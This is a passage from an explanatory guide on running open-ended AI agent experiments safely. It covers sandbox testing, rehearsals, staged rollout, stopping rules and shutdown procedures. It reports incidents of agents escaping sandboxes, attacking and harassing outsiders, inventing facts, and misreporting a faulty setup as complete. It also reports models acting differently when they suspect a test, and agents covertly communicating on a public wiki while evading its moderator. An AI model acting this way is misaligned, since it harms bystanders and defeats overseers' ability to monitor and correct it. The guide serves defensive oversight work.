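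Anthropic goes further, asking its evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise this test closely, and it must run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The American agencies likewise recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

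That is sensible advice for a laboratory testing agents that can hack. A hobbyist running a forum experiment would do better to have a friend test the sandbox from a list of things to try, because asking a powerful model to attack a home-made sandbox could create a bigger risk than the run itself.

Strong defences can fail these tests too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that its red-teaming agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI used its strongest models to look for such faults, and most operators could not match that effort. They can compensate by removing things that could help agents escape, such as saved passwords and connections to the operator's other machines.

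Any change to the network, tools or model can undo a restriction, so the operator should repeat the basic tests before every launch. A script can run them in a few minutes.

### Rehearsing in a closed copy

In a rehearsal, the agents have the same models, instructions and tools as in the real run, but their email goes to inboxes the operator controls and their posts go to a private copy of the forum. Other agents or volunteers can play the public. Some should be friendly, but others should ignore messages or refuse, and at least one should demand that the agents stop. Invented companies should not share names with real ones. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

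A rehearsal should include all the agents, since five may not behave the way 50 do together. It can also test the monitor if the team plants a message that breaks the rules and times the alert. A monitor that relies on the agents' written reasoning can be misled. Anthropic found that monitors of this type would have missed its Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor should therefore check what the agents send.

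The number of rehearsals matters more than one might expect. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent rehearsals is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a single rehearsal would have had a 21% chance of revealing the problem, and the institute would have needed 13 rehearsals for a 95% chance. At the rate across all seven models, 10 in 122 runs, it would have needed 36. These figures are rough because some agents reused what others had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

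Few hobbyists can afford 13 rehearsals, let alone 36. Five rehearsals without a fault would rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that occur in at least 45% of runs. Rehearsals are therefore useful for finding common faults, but the limits on what agents can send have to protect against rare ones.

### Widening access in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk uses of agents before giving them more autonomy, privileges and scope. Software companies commonly work this way, often releasing a change to a few users first. Gradual expansion suits open-ended runs particularly well because some faults appear only when real people reply.

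The earlier example of 50 agents sending up to four outward messages each per day for 30 days could proceed as follows:

| Days | Agents | Human approval | Most messages possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5 | Every message | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 |
| 4–10 | 15 | First message to each person | 15 × 4 × 7 = 420 |
| 11–30 | 50 | First message to each person | 50 × 4 × 20 = 4,000 |

The total is 4,480 messages, about a quarter fewer than the 6,000 possible if all 50 agents started at once. The larger benefit is in the first three days, when a fault could affect at most 60 messages instead of 600, and a person would read each of them before it went out.

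Three days is about the shortest useful first stage. In the AI Village, most agents wrote five to ten accurate emails about their puzzle before they began inventing facts. At four messages a day, each agent can write 12 in three days, which is just enough to detect the same problem. An agent that sends only one a day would need longer.

The operator should write down beforehand what would justify each increase, such as no false claims in the last 20 drafts and no unanswered complaints. Otherwise the increase will probably happen on schedule whatever the drafts look like. If a later stage goes badly, the operator should return the run to the previous stage while finding out why. Staging takes time and can spoil an experiment whose agents all need to start together. For such an experiment, the operator can launch all 50 at once but hold every message for approval during the first few days.

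### What red teams can lend

Red teams attack systems with the owner's permission, and they have long had conventions for keeping these attacks legal and contained. Before a test, the parties normally sign a document that authorises it, defines its scope, lists off-limits targets and names emergency contacts. These conventions were written for people testing a consenting client, and some fit open-ended runs much better than others.

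*Written authorisation* works only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired Coalfire to test security there, and the men carried a letter confirming this. But the sheriff said the state had no authority to permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

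An operator of agents has the same problem, but with many more property owners. A forum's administrators can allow agents to post there, and a model's developer can allow a tester to switch off its filters. The UK AI Security Institute had a developer's permission to do that, but this permission could not cover a volunteer maintaining somebody else's software. For an open run, the operator should get written permission from each service the agents will use heavily and from the owner of any system they will test. A service's permission doesn't mean that its users have agreed.

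*Scope* transfers well if the operator enforces it in software. A human tester who reaches the edge of the agreed network can usually recognise it and phone the client, but an agent may miss the edge or decide that crossing it is justified. The scope therefore has to appear both in the agents' instructions, as the American agencies recommend, and in the allowlist that enforces it.

A list of off-limits targets is useful only as a second layer of protection. In an ordinary red-team exercise, the contract already confines the testers to one client, and the list protects a few fragile machines belonging to that client. On the open internet, such a list would leave everyone not on it exposed. It can still help the gateway block contact with emergency services, hospitals, people who have complained and anyone whose address the agents shouldn't have.

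The *emergency contact* carries over almost unchanged, and the complaints address in each message can serve as one. The American guidance also recommends a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. The person who answers must be able to stop the run without having to reach someone else who may be unavailable.

The legal *safe harbour* is the hardest part to transfer. Many companies promise not to sue or report security researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a company's promise covers only its own systems and generally requires researchers to avoid harming users. An operator can't get such a promise from thousands of strangers, or credibly promise to follow the rules while letting the agents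 decide what to do. A safe harbour for security research also wouldn't protect an operator whose agents defame someone.

Safe harbour could be more useful if the operator offered it to outsiders, promising not to take action against those who test the run in good faith and report what they find. Wiz found Moltbook's open database within minutes of looking, and an explicit promise might encourage others to look sooner. The operator should forbid testers from reading more private data than they need to prove the fault.

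### A checklist for the 50-agent run

The checklist below is for the hobbyist's run of 50 agents with email accounts and access to one public forum. Its limits on spending and credentials are judgement calls, and an operator with different needs could reasonably choose others.

| Item | Limit | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Email and one forum | A log in which a script in the agents' environment tries and fails to reach an outside server owned by the operator |
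| Messages | 4 per agent and 200 in total in any 24 hours; 4,480 over the run | A test with the total limit set to 5, in which the software refuses the sixth message even when several agents send at once |
| Spending | No means of payment; $20 a day and $600 in total for model use | A billing page showing a prepaid balance with automatic top-up switched off, and a log of the agents stopping at a lowered daily cap |
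| Accounts | 50 mailboxes and 50 forum accounts, all created by the operator | A list of all 100 accounts, and a failed attempt to register another one from inside the environment |
| Run time | 30 days, with passwords or access tokens that expire every 24 hours | A log showing that the agents lost access when nobody renewed them |
| Instructions | Permitted and forbidden actions stated; agents cannot edit the file | The file itself, and a log of a refused attempt to change it |
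| Goal | Achievable without money or false claims | A rehearsal in which agents achieved it, or a written account of how a person could |
| Rehearsal | Five closed rehearsals with all 50 agents | Complete logs of all five, including any that went wrong |
| Monitor | Checks every outward message and alerts a named person | The time between a planted forbidden message and that person's response |
| Shutdown | Every outward action stops within ten minutes | A timed test during a busy rehearsal, with scheduled tasks running and email waiting to go out |
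| Permission and contact | The forum's administrators agree; a person answers complaints | The written agreement, and a reply to the reviewer's own test message |

The message test needs several agents sending at once because a limit that works for one agent may fail for 50. If two programs check the counter at the same moment, both can send a message when only one more is allowed.

Renewing the agents' access each day takes the hobbyist about a minute. If the hobbyist falls ill or loses interest, the run ends by itself within a day. This is much better than the usual default, where agents keep running until somebody remembers to stop them.

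A reviewer should not accept any of these items on the operator's word or on an agent's report that it has tested them. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent reported a faulty setup as complete. A screenshot of a settings page is only slightly better evidence, because it shows the settings the operator chose rather than what the software does. The reviewer should repeat at least the tests of messages, accounts and shutdown in person, which would take an hour or two with the scripts ready.

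A message can stay within every limit on the list and still hurt its recipient, so a person has to read the drafts to catch such messages.

### Whether restricted tests understate the danger

The usual argument for open access is that a restricted agent shows less of what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access partly because real attackers have it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. Removing tools can leave this bound far below what the system could do with them. An operator who sees agents behave well in a simulated forum may then be too confident about how they will behave in a real one.

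Agents may also behave better because they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of samples, while several newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models also recognised much more often that someone was testing whether they act as intended. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the models had improved or become better at spotting tests.

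Agents can also behave worse in a simulation than they would in reality. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the institute's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tools were returning made-up results, and it attempted an attack in 32%. It may have behaved more recklessly than it would have on the real internet. An operator therefore can't correct simulated results by assuming that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse.

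This is a serious problem for judging the agents' character from a rehearsal, but a much smaller one for testing the controls. Whether the mail software refuses a message over the limit doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly holds that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The controls should therefore be strong enough that the launch doesn't depend on the agents behaving well in rehearsal.

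Open access did reveal behaviour that closed tests had missed. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not lead it to expect misconduct this severe, and the institute built its 100 scenarios only after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Those scenarios then produced the behaviour often, without involving any real people. Their 60% rate isn't comparable with the nine runs in 43, because each scenario began with an account of failed attempts at the task. But the result does show that a closed test can bring out bad behaviour when its designers know what to try.

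Developers seem increasingly willing to give up some realism. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Operators of social experiments can take a less drastic approach by letting agents draft messages to real people, holding the drafts for approval and studying the rejected ones. They won't learn how strangers would have responded to the rejected messages, but that knowledge rarely justifies exposing people to them.

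Some questions, particularly in security research, will still need runs with fewer restrictions, and those runs belong in tier 4. In any published result, the operator should state which channels were closed and which messages a person held back, so that readers don't mistake the behaviour of restricted agents for how they would behave without limits.

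## Deciding in advance when to stop

When a run goes wrong, the experiment may also have just become interesting, and operators tend to judge badly whether to end it. They should therefore write the stopping rules before launch, when they don't yet know what they would be giving up.

The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun left the agent running for six days after it published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had rejected its code. The attack came 8 hours into a stretch of activity that continued for another 51. The following week, Shambaugh found the agent still submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences. The operator could have switched it off, although the agent argued in a public comment that an operator could do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

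The operator later described the agent's setup in some detail but never explained the delay. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was "too interested in seeing their social experiment play out to pull the plug". This is a guess by the person the agent attacked, and a distracted or embarrassed operator might also have delayed. The agent apologised and did not attack anyone else, so the extra six days may have caused little further harm, though that was mostly luck.

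### The Stanford Prison Experiment

A much older experiment, on people, shows an experimenter's judgement failing in a similar way. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo paid students $15 a day to play guards and prisoners in a basement at Stanford University for up to two weeks. In *Reflections on the Stanford Prison Experiment*, written with Maslach and Haney, Zimbardo recalls that the university's ethics board approved the study with only minor conditions. One was that the researchers provide fire extinguishers, which the guards later used as weapons against the prisoners.

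The prisoners in the Stanford prison experiment rebelled on the second day. The guards responded by stripping them, withholding meals and putting them in solitary confinement. Within 36 hours of the first arrests, the researchers had to release a prisoner who was screaming and crying uncontrollably. They released four more over the following days but continued the experiment until the sixth day. Philip Zimbardo, who led the experiment, later wrote that he should have ended it when the first prisoner broke down.

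The experiment did have a stopping rule, but it protected the simulation rather than the participants. The researchers had told the guards that the study would end if the prisoners escaped.

Zimbardo partly blamed his two roles. As principal investigator he was responsible for the participants, but he also played the prison's superintendent and wanted to keep the prison running. Christina Maslach, a psychologist he was dating, changed his mind. She came to help with interviews on the fifth evening. When he excitedly told her to look at a line of hooded, chained prisoners on their way to the toilet, she felt sick, and they argued late into the night. He ended the experiment the next morning.

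More than 50 people, including parents, a priest and other psychologists, had already visited the prison without objecting, according to the Stanford University News Service (1997). Maslach thinks she reacted differently because she arrived late and had no role in the prison, while everyone else had adjusted to it gradually. She is not sure she would have spoken up if she had been on the research team, or a student who needed a recommendation from Zimbardo.

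These are the recollections of people who had told the story for 25 years, and critics have questioned what the experiment proves about human nature. Their accounts are still good evidence about stopping, because Zimbardo had every reason to make the delay look better than he did. He was present throughout the roughly four days between the first breakdown and the end of the experiment.

Zimbardo still wanted ethics boards to allow some controversial experiments under close supervision, with someone checking the videotapes every day and an independent overseer who could raise the alarm at any time. This suits open-ended runs because no board can assess beforehand how they will go. But Maslach succeeded largely because Zimbardo cared what she thought, so an overseer of agents should have the power to stop a run without first having to persuade the person running it.

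### How clinical trials decide

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. Many large clinical trials have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of outside experts who review the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. According to a draft from the American drug regulator, the FDA, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), members should have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, and people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. The committee works under a written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols.

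American drug regulations require such a committee only for emergency research on patients who have not given consent. Bystanders in an open run have not consented either, and nobody has told them an experiment is under way. They have a similar claim to independent monitoring, though the likely harm is usually much smaller.

The charter matters because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose researchers test a useless drug once, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they instead test the accumulating results four times at the same standard and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 6%. Ellenberg (2012) recounts in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that investigators in early trials often stopped as soon as a result looked significant, so some of their findings were unreliable.

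Statisticians solved this in the 1970s and 1980s by setting stricter boundaries for the early checks. Teaching material from the University of Washington (2016) gives an example with four checks. A study can stop for benefit only if the probability of chance alone producing such a strong result is below 0.00001 at the first check, 0.0015 at the second, 0.009 at the third and 0.022 at the last. These boundaries keep the overall chance of a false positive at 2.5%.

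Committees usually need less evidence to stop a study for harm than to stop it for benefit. The same should apply to experiments with agents. A suspicion that the agents are deceiving strangers should be enough to pause the experiment, while a claim that they have learned to behave needs much better evidence.

Ellenberg argues that a committee should apply the agreed criteria unless something unexpected changes the balance of benefit and risk. If members would ignore a boundary just because they don't believe the result, they should have asked for a stricter one at the start. The same applies to an operator who reaches the complaint limit and then decides that the complainers are oversensitive.

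Independence can also fail in practice. Ellenberg describes how the US government institute that funded a large trial of women's health would not let the monitoring committee meet without institute staff, and sometimes pressed the committee about what to recommend. Such pressure is harder to resist when members depend on the funder for their research grants. The institute later began to allow private sessions.

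A full committee would be excessive for 50 agents and a forum. The FDA accepts that convening one may be impractical for a short trial, and suggests an independent monitor or planned pauses before each increase in dose. The operator of a short run can similarly pause for a check before adding agents.

### Pausing before halting

A monitoring committee meets every few weeks or months, which is too slow for agents that can send 200 messages in a day. Stock exchanges have rules for faster systems. American markets compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day (Sidley, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, 2020).

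Individual shares also have their own limits, based on their average price over the previous five minutes, so trading in one company's shares can pause while the rest of the market carries on. An operator could similarly suspend a single agent after one bad draft and pause the whole population when several agents have the same problem.

An exchange's thresholds for pausing trading are public and the pause is automatic, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether it is bad enough to stop. A short pause also does little harm, so the exchange can set the first threshold fairly low. Operators of agent experiments will hesitate to stop if they think it means ending the experiment. If the first response is a pause of a few hours, they lose very little by stopping mistakenly.

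The automatic restart is less suitable for agents. Traders can use a 15-minute pause to read the news and reconsider, but agents that resume with the same memories and instructions will probably do the same thing again. Software should be able to pause a run, but only a person should be able to restart it.

### Three kinds of stopping rule

Some events are serious enough to justify stopping after one case, while others matter only when they become common. The FDA makes a similar distinction for drug reactions. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, can be enough to suspect a drug. A heart attack in a trial of older people could have happened without the drug, so the committee has to compare rates.

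A *first-event rule* pauses the run after one occurrence. Four events belong in every open run's list:

1. An agent deceives a bystander about something that could affect what they do, such as an invented endorsement or a false identity.
2. An agent gains or attempts unauthorised access to an account or computer.
3. An agent threatens someone or tries to punish them.
4. The logs stop recording outward actions.

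The fourth does not harm anyone directly, but without logs the operator can't tell whether the other three have happened. Software can detect missing logs within minutes by checking that each sent message has a matching log entry. It can also detect many attempts at unauthorised access. A blocked attempt should count, since the next one may succeed.

A person usually has to judge whether an agent has deceived or threatened someone. Agents make so many factual mistakes that stopping for any false statement would end most runs on the first day. The rule should cover only sent messages containing falsehoods that could harm someone by misleading them. If a false claim appears in a rejected draft, it is enough for the monitor to correct the agent, unless the same claim keeps coming back. The triggers should also depend more on what agents do than on what they write to themselves, because visible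 reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for monitoring.

When the Village's agents made false claims about Heifer International, a first-event rule would have paused the run after the first email with the invented endorsement. The agents could have resumed the same day with corrected memory files.

A *rate rule* pauses the run when a tolerable kind of event becomes too frequent. Complaints suit this kind of rule because some people will object to any unsolicited message, however honest and polite. The rule could also cover bounced emails, rejected drafts and repeated messages to the same person.

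A *date or budget rule* ends the run when it reaches a fixed day, number of messages or amount of money, even if nothing has gone wrong. An operator who wants to continue must then justify it, whereas without the rule the run continues because nobody has decided to stop it. A date alone is poor protection, since the prison experiment's planned end was still eight days away when Zimbardo stopped it. The operator should also end a run early if it can no longer answer its question. The Village's survey reached that point once the agents were collecting answers without the conditions they wanted to compare.

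### Setting a complaint limit

A rate rule needs a numerical threshold. The hobbyist's 50 agents can send at most 200 outward messages a day. If the hobbyist and the reviewer agree to tolerate complaints about 0.5% of them, the expected number is at most 200 × 0.005 = 1 complaint a day. The 0.5% is a value judgement, and many people who resent a message will delete it without complaining.

Even if the true rate is exactly 0.5%, some days will have three complaints and others none. If complaints arrive independently, their daily number roughly follows a *Poisson distribution*. With an average of λ complaints a day, the probability of exactly *k* is:

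*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

Here λ is 1, so the probability of four or more complaints in a day is 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 1.9%. Over the 30-day run, the chance of at least one such day is 1 − (1 − 0.019)³⁰, or about 44%. This is the hobbyist's chance of a *false stop*, meaning a pause even though the rate never rose above the agreed level.

The last column of this table supposes that the true rate has risen fivefold, to an average of five complaints a day:

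| Pause at this many complaints in a day | Chance on an ordinary day | Chance of at least one false stop in 30 days | Chance on a day when the rate is five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0% | 92% | 88% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 44% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.37% | 10% | 56% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 2% | 38% |

Five is a sensible limit for this run, with about a 10% chance of a false stop over the month. If the rate rises fivefold, the limit triggers on 56% of days, so the problem has roughly a one in five chance of going unnoticed for two days. An operator who can restart within an hour might prefer a limit of four. Someone whose agents contact people in distress should probably accept even more false stops.

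A daily limit of five is poor at detecting slower deterioration. If the rate doubles to two complaints a day, the limit triggers on only about 5% of days. Adding a weekly limit of 14 helps. At the normal rate of seven complaints a week, the chance of 14 or more is about 1.3% in any one week, or 5% over four weeks. If the rate has doubled, the chance is about 54% each week. Using both limits raises the chance of a false stop over the run to at most about 15%.

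The limit also has to change as the run grows. In the staged launch described earlier, five agents send up to 20 messages a day for the first three days. A limit of five complaints a day would stop the run only if at least a quarter of those messages caused complaints. At the tolerated rate, complaints would average 0.1 a day, so a limit of two protects against false stops about as well as a limit of five does later. For the second stage, with 60 messages a day, the equivalent limit is three. The chance of a false stop over the whole staged run is about 11%.

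Stopping on a bad day also distorts the results. If a run has one complaint on each of its first three days and five on the fourth, stopping then gives an average of two a day, even if the true rate is one. Ellenberg reports a long dispute about the same bias in medicine, where trials that stop early because the treatment appears to work tend to show larger effects than those that continue. Some statisticians reply that the bias is small and correctable. Either way, an operator who publishes results should give the planned length of the run and the rule that ended it.

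### When agents copy one another

The Poisson calculation assumes that complaints are independent, but agents read the same files and pick up one another's phrases. If one agent writes a message that annoys people and four others copy it, the complaints will arrive together.

Suppose complaints always come in groups of five, with one group every five days on average. The average is still one complaint a day, but the chance of at least one group on a given day is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The limit of five would therefore trigger on about 18% of days instead of 0.37%, and a false stop during the month would be almost certain.

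Copying also makes quiet periods less reassuring. The chance of getting no complaints in three days is 5% if complaints are independent, but 55% if they come in groups of five. An operator who adds agents after three days without complaints could easily be expanding a run with the same average complaint rate as one that produced many complaints in that time.

Real complaints won't come in such neat groups, but the operator can look for clustering in rehearsals by counting how many drafts a reviewer rejects each day. The variance of these counts would equal their mean in a Poisson distribution, and would be five times the mean in the example with groups of five. A ratio of variance to mean well above 1 suggests that the table's percentages are wrong for this population.

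When false stops become more common, it is usually better to keep the limit and accept more pauses, but make them short, than to raise the limit until false stops are rare again. A message that offends five people in a day is worth a pause even if the monthly average looks acceptable. The monitor should also group the complaints by cause. If all five concern the same sentence, removing it from the agents' instructions and memories may be enough, but five unrelated complaints suggest a more general problem.

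### How much harm happens before shutdown

A good limit is of little use if nobody acts on it. The number of harmful actions before a run stops is roughly:

*H* = *r* × (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃)

Here *r* is the number of harmful actions an hour, *T*₁ is the time until somebody notices, *T*₂ is the time they take to decide, and *T*₃ is the time from the decision to the last outward action.

Suppose a fault affects every message the 50 agents send. They send 200 a day, or about 8.3 an hour. If the hobbyist notices after 12 hours, decides within an hour and needs ten minutes to stop everything, about 110 faulty messages go out. If the hobbyist notices after two hours instead, about 26 go out. Halving the shutdown time to five minutes would prevent less than one faulty message.

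The documented cases differ greatly in where the time went:

| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Prison Experiment | Almost none | About four days | Overnight |
| AI Village's unsolicited emails | Staff knew by 21 November 2025 | At least five weeks | Under a day, by instruction |
| MJ Rathbun | Unknown | Up to six days | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | About three days | Under an hour, including shutdown | Included in the previous figure |

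In the first two cases, the people in charge knew what was happening and continued. The same is probably true of MJ Rathbun's operator, who says the agent reported the angry responses to its post. A stopping rule would have helped most in these cases, because the decision would have been made before launch instead of over several days. The UK institute decided quickly but had no live monitor, so it needed faster detection. Its agents took an average of one unsanctioned action every four hours, so they would have taken very few if an alert had come in the first hour.

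The table is a rough comparison, because the Village's agents were not emailing strangers throughout those five weeks. Willison quotes Binksmith as saying that they had not contacted many people until shortly before Christmas. The delay mattered because the next goal gave the agents a new reason to write to strangers while the old permission was still in place.

The formula also assumes a steady rate. The Morris worm spread by copying itself, so each hour of delay did more damage than the last. When agents can launch copies or recruit others, the operator should plan for a much shorter total time. An enforced limit on messages helps because it caps *H* however slowly people react. The 50 agents can't send more than 200 messages in any 24 hours, even if the hobbyist sleeps through the night.

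### Shutting everything down

Telling the agents to stop is a request, and some of them may not read it for half an hour. A shutdown has to remove their ability to act. The following order is a proposal, and it deals with outsiders first:

1. Block all outgoing traffic at the gateway, including emails waiting to go out.
2. Cancel the keys that let the agents use their models. This stops every copy that relies on those keys, including copies the operator doesn't know about.
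3. Change the passwords on every account and sign out all existing sessions, because a session can survive a change of password.
4. Switch off scheduled and background jobs.
5. Save the logs, memory files and disks, then turn off the machines.
6. Search the logs and mailboxes for accounts or copies the agents created elsewhere.
7. Watch for further activity for at least as long as the longest interval in the schedule.

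The second step is easy if each run has its own key. If several projects share a key, the operator will hesitate to cancel it. An operator who uses models from several companies, as MJ Rathbun's did, has to cancel a key with each company. Downloaded models run without a company's key, so the operator has to find and stop every machine running them.

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss. In the software that Shapira and colleagues used, a job could run in its own session, separate from the agent's main conversation, and send its results straight to a chat channel. Agents could also list unfinished steps in the file they read every 30 minutes, so an agent restarted with its old files might resume that work. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to create reminders for almost everything and manage them itself. An operator who does this may have no list of what is due to run. Some jobs run only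 once a day, so an hour without activity after shutdown is little evidence that every job has stopped.

Accounts on outside services are harder to find. The best places to look are confirmation emails and the gateway's record of visited sites. If the agents registered for free webmail, the operator would not have the password. Another agent can use a forgotten account, as happened in the tests at the UK AISI, so stopping one run may be pointless if the next can pick up what it left behind.

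Agents that belong to other people need a different plan. The operator of a shared forum can block their access but can't turn off their owners' computers. If the agents download a shared checklist, as Moltbook's did, a stop instruction in that file would probably reach many of them, but they might not follow it. Before admitting an agent, the platform should require its owner to provide an emergency contact and agree to switch the agent off within a set time, such as an hour. It should block the agents of any owner who doesn't respond.

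The operator should rehearse the whole sequence while the agents are working. The person who carries it out in a real emergency may never have done it before, so the instructions should fit on one page and include the location of every key.

### Who can stop and who can restart

In a clinical trial, the monitoring committee only recommends, and the sponsor decides. This can work when a decision can safely take a few days. In an open run, the monitor should be able to pause everything immediately and explain afterwards. The monitor of a tier 4 run should also have the power to end it.

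The monitor should not depend on the operator for a job, a grant or a reference. A hobbyist can ask another hobbyist, ideally one who is not following the experiment for fun. Maslach's account also suggests bringing in someone new from time to time, because a person who watches the agents every day gets used to what they do. For a month-long run, an outsider could spend an hour each week reading a random sample of messages without hearing the operator's explanation first.

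A monitor must be on duty whenever the agents are working, with a substitute in case of illness. The email to Rob Pike went out on Christmas Day, when few organisations have anyone at their desks. If no monitor is available, the run should pause. Larger operators should also promise in writing not to penalise a monitor for stopping a run unnecessarily. Ellenberg reports that members of clinical trial monitoring committees worry about lawsuits, and that some funders now provide legal cover for them.

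Bystanders should not be able to end a run, because one hostile stranger could then end every experiment. But anyone should be able to stop the agents from contacting them again, and the run should pause while someone checks any credible report of a first-event trigger. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down, but he had nobody to ask until the operator came forward.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. The operator should first identify the cause of the problem, make a change that would prevent a recurrence, and show in a closed copy that the change works. The instruction MJ Rathbun's operator gave, "You should act more professional", would not meet this requirement because it neither identified the fault nor set a limit. The monitor and the original reviewer should both agree to the restart, except after an obvious false alarm, when the monitor alone can approve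 it. The run should then resume at an earlier stage, with fewer agents and a person approving every message.

Sometimes an experiment can be made safe enough without stopping it. The FDA lists alternatives to ending a trial, such as lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or telling participants about a newly discovered danger. An operator could similarly lower the message limit, close the channel that caused the problem, or stop contacting one group of people. If the operator pauses outward actions, the agents can keep working inside the closed environment, so the pause need not waste the whole experiment.

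The operator may tighten the stopping rules at any time but should need the reviewer's agreement to loosen them. The rules should also limit restarts. It would be reasonable to end the run at the third pause for the same cause, since by then two attempted fixes have failed.

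## Cleaning up, telling those affected and reporting incidents

Stopping a run doesn't remove what the agents left on other people's websites and in their inboxes. The operator still has to preserve the logs, find everything the agents left, remove it with the host's agreement, tell the people affected, report the incident and decide what to publish. This order is a suggestion, but if something the agents left could still hurt somebody, such as a malicious file or an exposed password, the operator should warn that person before doing anything else.

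### The wiki incident

DseWiki is a site where German software developers once kept shared notes. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks began leaving answers there for one another, although OpenAI had meant them only to read the web. The dates below come mainly from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026).

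| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them |
| 16 June | A burst of about 13,000 edits in a week begins |
| 19 June | Agents notice the moderator's deletions and start making backup copies |
| 21–22 June | Visitors from OpenAI addresses look at the wiki, and the activity stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits |
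| 9–13 July | Other OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report on that break-in leaves out the wiki |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish what they found |

The moderator noticed within nine days, which is quick for a site that normally got two edits a year. But he was deleting pages by hand, and the site received 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. Some agents posed as the site's administrator, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, and a moderator can't tell from a username whom to contact.

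Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they found the posts while searching the web for other stray agents after the Hugging Face break-in. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* lists their evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI: the account names, the 98.5% of suspected edits that came from Microsoft's cloud service, and visits to the wiki from OpenAI addresses. Many companies use that cloud service, so the 98.5% figure is weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

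News reports give two different totals, mostly because they count different things. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki. The Reuters figure of "more than 15,000" is a cautious minimum for DseWiki alone, so it is consistent with the researchers' count. An operator who publishes a count should state which sites it covers and whether it refers to edits, pages or messages.

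### Concealment or a missing standard

OpenAI, quoted in TNW's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, first said that it could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not reviewed. It also disputed that the agents' behaviour amounted to hacking. A day later it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident". It described this as misalignment, meaning that a system doesn't do what people intended, and as similar to cases it had already shared. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases, and promised to publish one within weeks.

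Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the statement left out what OpenAI had known and when. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI knew by 22 June, because its visits to the wiki came just before the posts stopped.

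Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the silence a cover-up. His strongest evidence is a letter of 31 August in which OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress. The letter didn't mention the wiki, although he thought one question clearly asked about such cases. Willison found a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites.

OpenAI has a reasonable point about the lack of an industry standard. Nobody has documented lasting damage from the agents, and if a company announced every strange thing its agents did, the important cases would be harder to notice. But the lack of a standard is a weak excuse for leaving the incident out of a reply to a direct question, and OpenAI didn't need a standard to write to a single moderator. The public evidence shows that OpenAI stayed silent, but it doesn't establish why.

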